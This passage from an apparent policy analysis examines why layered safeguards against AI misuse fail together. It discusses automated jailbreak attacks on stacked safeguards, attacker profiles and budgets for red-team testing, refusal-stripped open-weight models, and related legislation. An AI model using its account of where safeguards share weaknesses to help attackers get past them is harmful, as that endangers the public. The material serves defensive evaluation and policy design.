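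Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use attackers that adapted. They ran automated attacks on seven safeguards around a small open-weight model, first separately and then together. Without the strongest safeguard, the other six together let through 57% of attacks, more than the 47% predicted by counting only the harmful requests on which all six had failed separately.

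The six safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but no pair's failures overlapped clearly more than those of two runs of the same attack on the model without safeguards. Much of the overlap arose because the model complied with some requests more readily than others. These differences in difficulty explained 71% of the association between failures on this model and 34% on a second, more cautious one.

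The strongest safeguard let through 3% of one automated attacker's attempts and 19% of another's, although the second made only about a thirtieth as many tries per request. A layer's failure rate therefore depends on the attacker, so a developer can't measure it once and multiply it by the rates of other layers. Both studies support the idea that layers share hard cases, but neither compared people of different skill levels, so they don't show how large the effect is for moderately skilled attackers.

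### Whether the weakness is systematic

The claim that safeguards "systematically" miss moderately skilled attackers could refer to what companies write or to what happens in actual attacks. Littlewood and Strigini point out a similar confusion in engineering, where engineers call a software fault systematic because the same conditions will always trigger it, however often those conditions arise. A published jailbreak may work every time until the developer fixes it but help only the few people who can use the answers. The claim holds in actual attacks only if the same skill weakens all the layers of safeguards and real attackers have that skill.

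If policy documents share a mistaken assumption about attackers, that is weak evidence that every safeguard is weaker as a result. Developers have planned or tested some safeguards, such as weight security and Anthropic's cyber filters, against more skilled attackers, even where a threshold concerns novices. Some safeguards may therefore stop the relevant attackers even if the assumption in the documents is wrong.

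Safeguards can also fail together when their designers shared no assumption about attackers. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, this requires only that some inputs are hard for every designer to handle. For example, a toxicologist's question may be hard to classify both for a model trained to refuse harmful requests and for a filter, even if one team designed for novices and the other for experts.

A mistaken assumption does the most damage when it determines how companies test. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs more alike. Something similar could happen if every safeguard team tested against a simulated novice, because each team would fix the holes that novices find and leave those that take more skill to find.

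If every layer in the three-layer example failed half as often against novices, the breach rate predicted by assuming independence would fall from 0.086% to 0.038% of attempts. But actual breaches would fall by less than 1%, because skilled attackers cause almost all of them, so a company could report progress on every layer while becoming hardly any safer.

Refusals and filters share a weakness against people who can make a harmful request look professional, and it is reasonable to call that weakness systematic. Part of account monitoring may share it. Identity checks can also fail against moderately skilled people, though often different ones and for a different reason. Weight security and the need for materials don't share the weakness, so the evidence doesn't support a single weakness that affects every safeguard.

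### Data that would measure the overlap

To measure the correlation, a developer would need to know how often each layer fails against each type of attacker, on the same attempts. Ordinary records lack this information because an attempt that one layer blocks never reaches the next. In a controlled test, the developer could let blocked attempts continue and record how the later layers respond. Testers with different skills would have to attempt the same tasks. Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommend measuring intrusion detectors by category of attack, since an average hides the differences that matter.

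Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measurements that are easy to confuse. Attacking each layer alone shows which harmful requests can get past it. Giving every layer the same prompts shows whether the layers fail on the same ones. Attacking the whole system shows what a real attacker could achieve, which the other two measurements can't show. Repeating an attack with the safeguards off would also show how much of the apparent overlap in failures comes from the requests themselves.

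Showing that layers fail together takes much less testing than showing that they fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 representative trials without a failure. Confirming the 0.086% rate that independence predicts in the three-layer example would require more than 5,000 such trials. But 100 attempts by skilled attackers should produce about 12 breaches, enough to refute the prediction.

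The real mix of attackers is harder to find out, because developers mostly know about the ones they caught. In *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, Bishop and Strigini address a similar problem in software, where engineers know only part of how difficulty varies. A developer could repeat the calculation for several plausible mixes. In the three-layer example, skilled attackers would still cause 91% of the breaches if they made only 1% of the attempts. The developer could therefore decide which weakness to repair without knowing their exact share.

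In biology, the AI developer has only the conversation and the DNA supplier has only the order, so neither can tell whether the same person got past both companies' safeguards.

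## Proposals for covering moderately skilled attackers, and their costs

Developers could set an earlier threshold where safeguards are triggered too late, use harder tests where safeguards are weak, and remove the exclusion where moderately skilled attackers are out of scope. Each change requires someone to describe these attackers first, and most would also inconvenience people who ask the same questions for honest reasons.

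### Stating the attacker before the test

Zhang proposes that developers profile the attacker on all six attributes before designing an evaluation. Each company's safety framework would contain its standing profiles, and the report published with each new model would explain how the tests matched them. An independent body would audit the framework whenever the profiles changed, and the tests whenever a new model came out. It would also keep a public register of profiles and results, with dangerous details removed, so that anyone could see which kinds of attacker the tests had not covered.

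The idea comes from medicine and economics, where researchers record their plans before they have results, which makes it harder to change the question afterwards. A profile would mainly expose weak safeguards, because readers could see if a filter had been tested only against novices. It wouldn't make the safeguards stronger. If a type of attacker were missing from every profile, readers could also see that the company had excluded it, whether or not the company had admitted this.

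Two of Zhang's examples show why a label such as "moderately capable" is not enough to design a test. A radicalised graduate researcher knows biology but hardly uses AI, so the test should give planning tasks to participants with doctorates. A criminal gang of five is good with AI but knows little about its targets, so the test should measure whether a model speeds up research on those targets over several sessions.

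Zhang argues that a common form isn't too rigid for companies that worry about different attackers, because it doesn't make them agree on who matters and only makes their disagreements visible. A more practical worry is whether auditors could do the job, since Zhang's own ratings sometimes differ from the written definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules relies on severe-risk evaluations and outside audits whose methods do not yet exist.

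*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Profiles would at least give those auditors a specific claim to check.

### From a profile to a test

The small funded group imagined earlier shows how a profile could determine the design of a test. The figures are invented.

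| Attribute and tier | The group | What the test should allow |
|---|---|---|
| AI skill, 2 | One member can run a downloaded model | Hosted and open-weight models, including copies that others have stripped of refusals |
| Knowledge, 3 | One biologist with a master's degree and no weapons experience | One such biologist in each team |
| Organisation, 2 | Five people with an informal leader | Teams of five who divide the work over many sessions |
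| Infrastructure, 3 | A small private laboratory | Similar equipment, with harmless substitutes for dangerous materials |
| Money, 3 | $500,000, including $50,000 for AI | The same spending limits |
| Time, 5 | Nine months | As long as the testers can afford, with the shortfall stated |

The participants would be people who fit the profile, and other teams would need to work under the same conditions without AI to measure the uplift. Choosing the tools is harder, because attackers in this group cannot alter a model's weights but can download a copy that someone else has altered. A test that offered only the original models would therefore understate the risk.

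No trial can match the group's time. Five people working 40 hours a week for nine months put in about 7,800 hours, while a four-week trial gives them 800. Zhang suggests handing participants the parts of the task that the attacker could do unaided, so that they spend their time on the steps where AI might matter. Participants also need to practice using the models before the trial starts, because a real group would have months to learn how. METR reports that 40% of participants in Active Site's laboratory trial never uploaded an image to the models, although images might have helped them find out what had gone wrong.

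The right number of attempts depends on how the group learns whether an attempt has worked. At $50 for a long attempt, roughly what AISI estimated for a hacking exercise with one open model, the AI budget buys 1,000 attempts. That is a fair limit if a computer can check the result. If the biologist must spend four hours checking each plan, and can use half of about 1,560 working hours for this, the limit is 195. If only a three-week experiment can show whether an attempt worked, and the group runs one experiment at a time, the limit is 13.

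If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, the group would have a 23% chance of at least one success in 13 attempts and a 98% chance in 195.

Testers can also use the calculation to find which resource limits the group. When the biologist has to check the plans, halving the AI budget would make no difference, but adding a second biologist would double the number of attempts. Testers could vary one attribute at a time and report which changes matter, which would be more useful than arguing over whether $500,000 is the right sum.

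### Trials with technicians, students and skilled AI users

Trials with trained people would address late triggers by showing when models begin to help such people. METR recommends piloting trials with experts now and running in-depth trials about twice a year, separately from the release schedule. Companies could fund the trials jointly, or government AI safety institutes could run them. The results would show whether the quick tests companies run on each new model are reliable.

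Comparing technicians, biology students and skilled AI users would be useful because each group lacks something different. Students have little practical experience, technicians know little theory, and skilled AI users may lack both but get more out of a model. If technicians gained much more than students on the same laboratory task, for example, that would suggest that AI was better at supplying theory than manual skill.

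If trials ran every six months, the warning would often come after a model's release. METR accepts this for hosted models if the risk of misuse in the meantime is low, because the company can still tighten its safeguards. The argument fails for open-weight models. METR also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good filters take months to build. Using the filters early would let companies find and correct blocks on harmless scientific questions.

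### Separate thresholds for each skill level

A more direct fix for a late trigger is to give moderately skilled attackers their own threshold, as Microsoft does at least in name. The wording could follow OpenAI's threshold for small organisations that carry out cyberattacks, which a model reaches by "removing existing bottlenecks" that keep such an organisation from expanding its operations. A model could similarly reach a biology threshold by removing the obstacle that stops a trained technician.

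More thresholds would make policies harder to apply, and Anthropic already found its existing thresholds ambiguous. Three skill levels in four subjects would make twelve thresholds. If each needed two trials a year, and each trial cost $1.9 million as Active Site's did, the total would be about $46 million a year. At four organisers per trial, the trials would also occupy nearly a hundred people.

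Companies could avoid most of this work by adding a threshold only where it would trigger a different safeguard. If they would use the same filter against technicians and novices, one threshold at the technician's level is enough. The drawback is that users would also face the filter on weaker models that now have lighter restrictions.

### Safeguard tests with stated attacker budgets

Safeguards that may be too weak need a different kind of test, in which developers report how much money, time and skill it took to defeat them. In its framework, as quoted by Zhang, Meta already promises to consider attackers' costs and their access to computing power, restricted materials and laboratories. Zhang argues that evaluations with very small budgets may underestimate attackers with substantial funds.

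Reporting a result for only one budget can mislead, though. Suppose a filter fails on 1% of tasks after $1,000 of effort, 8% after $10,000 and 60% after $100,000. The developer could truthfully call it robust against a lone hacker with RAND's OC2 budget of $10,000, but a crime syndicate with $1 million would probably defeat it. Reporting all three results would show roughly what budget an attacker needs before the filter often fails.

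Attack costs also fall as models improve, so an old test result may overstate how well a filter works. Developers would have to repeat the tests and date the results. They should count the cost of buying a jailbreak as well as of discovering one, because a criminal can choose whichever is cheaper.

### Sharing information about attackers

An attacker who splits a project among four AI companies shows each only a quarter of it, and someone banned by one company can move to the next. The companies' account monitoring would be stronger if they shared what they knew about attackers. Security firms already exchange such information in a common format called STIX. Zhang describes its fields for an attacker's type, role and sophistication, the last of which has seven levels.

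Competition law can discourage companies from cooperating. A draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would extend a 2015 law that lets companies share cyber threat data without antitrust liability, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But a law about cyber threats might not cover a suspicious conversation about virology.

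Sharing also spreads mistakes, because if one company wrongly bans a toxicologist, the others might do the same. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing attackers' methods, such as a new jailbreak or a pattern of stolen access keys, and investigating independently before banning anyone. This approach would work less well against an attacker who changed methods along with accounts, and not at all against someone running an open-weight model in private.

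### Whether the law requires developers to name attackers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company defines its capability thresholds, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A company may therefore set separate thresholds for novices and technicians, but the law doesn't require it to.

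If a company put an attacker profile in its framework, the duty to comply would give the profile legal force. That would make the profile more valuable to the public but would also give the company's lawyers a reason to keep it vague.

The California law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of what the middle group is likely to do. The harm from a single incident must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". A ransomware crew that directed a model through each break-in might therefore fall outside the definition even if it caused more than $1 billion in damage.

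New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Zhang cites New York's RAISE Act for its rules on publishing safety policies, and both that law and the EU's AI Act for their rules on disclosing how developers evaluate models. Zhang proposes adding attacker profiles to these policies and disclosures, and does not present the profiles as an existing legal requirement. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to name attackers, but only in their security goals.

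The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July version, required large developers to identify risk thresholds without specifying whose abilities the thresholds should concern. It directed a new official in the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and these requirements could have included attacker profiles. Unlike California's law, it also counted help with a "cyber weapon" that was not publicly available, so a crew directing the model could fall within its definition.

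Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues say the new version sets no binding federal safety standards and call it the least prescriptive of three serious proposals before Congress in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government safety standards. Its sponsors also promise mandatory safety frameworks and incident reporting in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

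These accounts of the three bills describe who would test models and who could block them, but they don't mention a duty to specify attackers. Regulators could still add one when they wrote the detailed standards. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so several more generations of models might be released before such a rule applied.

### Costs to legitimate users

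Honest technicians ask about the same procedures as the attackers these proposals are meant to stop, use the same equipment and often need help with the same failed experiments. Suppose 500,000 technicians and scientists use a model, ten of them plan an attack, and a check catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 500 innocent people for every attacker. The real number of attackers is probably far below ten, which would make that ratio higher.

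The harm to legitimate users who fit an attacker profile depends on how the developer responds. A short delay while someone reviews a question is tolerable, but a ban could halt a person's work. Verification helps the staff of established laboratories more than students, freelance security testers or little-known small companies. Developers could limit the harm by using profiles only to design tests of their filters, not to decide which users to suspect.

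Detailed profiles might also help attackers, who could learn that a company tests against five people but not fifteen. California lets developers redact published documents to protect public safety or cybersecurity if they explain the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the original for five years. Broad tiers are probably safe to publish. A list of the steps at which a model failed is more dangerous, but developers could show it to auditors without publishing it.

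Strict safeguards on hosted models may push people towards open ones. In an invented example, 100 attackers use a hosted model and 70 get the help they want. With stricter safeguards, only 20 would succeed if everyone stayed. If 40 left for an open-weight model good enough for their purpose, and 12 of the remaining 60 succeeded, the total would be 52. The stricter safeguards would still help, but much less than the company would conclude from its own figures, and nobody would be monitoring the 40 who left. This drawback is greatest for tasks that open models already do well.

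### Materials and patches before model restrictions

Ben_N argues for starting with physical controls, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders and limits on laboratory equipment and dangerous materials. Defenders would also get early access to powerful models. Broad restrictions on who may use a model would come last, because they concentrate power in a few companies and make it harder for everyone else to prepare. Ben_N also supports filters, monitoring and stricter conditions for releasing weights, so this position overlaps with the other proposals.

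Physical controls can partly make up for all three gaps because they don't depend on a developer's choice of threshold. Faster patching has the same advantage against cybercrime. Ben_N suspects that most cyberattacks would prompt more spending on defence and doubts that they could be catastrophic by themselves.

For crimes that open-weight models can already assist, patches and better passwords probably do more than another filter on a hosted model. But attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, which puts anyone who is slow to install the patch at greater risk.

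In biology, Ben_N's approach works only against attacks that need visible inputs and take long enough for the authorities to intervene. The funded group would probably have to buy equipment and order DNA. A technician might instead take materials from an employer's stock, and then the only physical control would be the laboratory's own checks on what its staff use.
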